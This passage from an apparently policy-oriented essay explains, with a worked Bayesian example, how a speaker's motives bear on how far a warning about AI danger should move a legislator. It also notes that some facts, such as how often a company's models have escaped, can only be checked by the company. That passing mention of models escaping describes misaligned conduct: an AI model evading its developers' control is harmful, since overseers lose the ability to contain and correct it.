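Motives affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and a chief executive then warns that it is. If the executive would give this warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and only 10% of the time when it wasn't, the senator should raise the estimate to 69%. If the executive profits from warnings and would give one 80% of the time even when there was no danger, the estimate should rise only to 22%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that a self-serving warning can still be weak evidence of danger, and that the executive's motive is no reason to conclude the warning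 is false.

Independent scientists can check many of the technical arguments. It is much harder for them to check facts that only the company has, such as how often its models have escaped, how they behaved in tests or how much computing power it uses for safety. When Casar (2026) asked Anthropic for the logs of its security incidents, the company did not release them, so he had to rely on its own account. In such cases a legislator has good reason to ask what the speaker gains from being believed. The answer will often differ within a single speech. An executive who warns that AI in general is dangerous may frighten some customers away, but saying that the company's own safeguards are the best in the industry helps sell its products, so that claim needs more proof.
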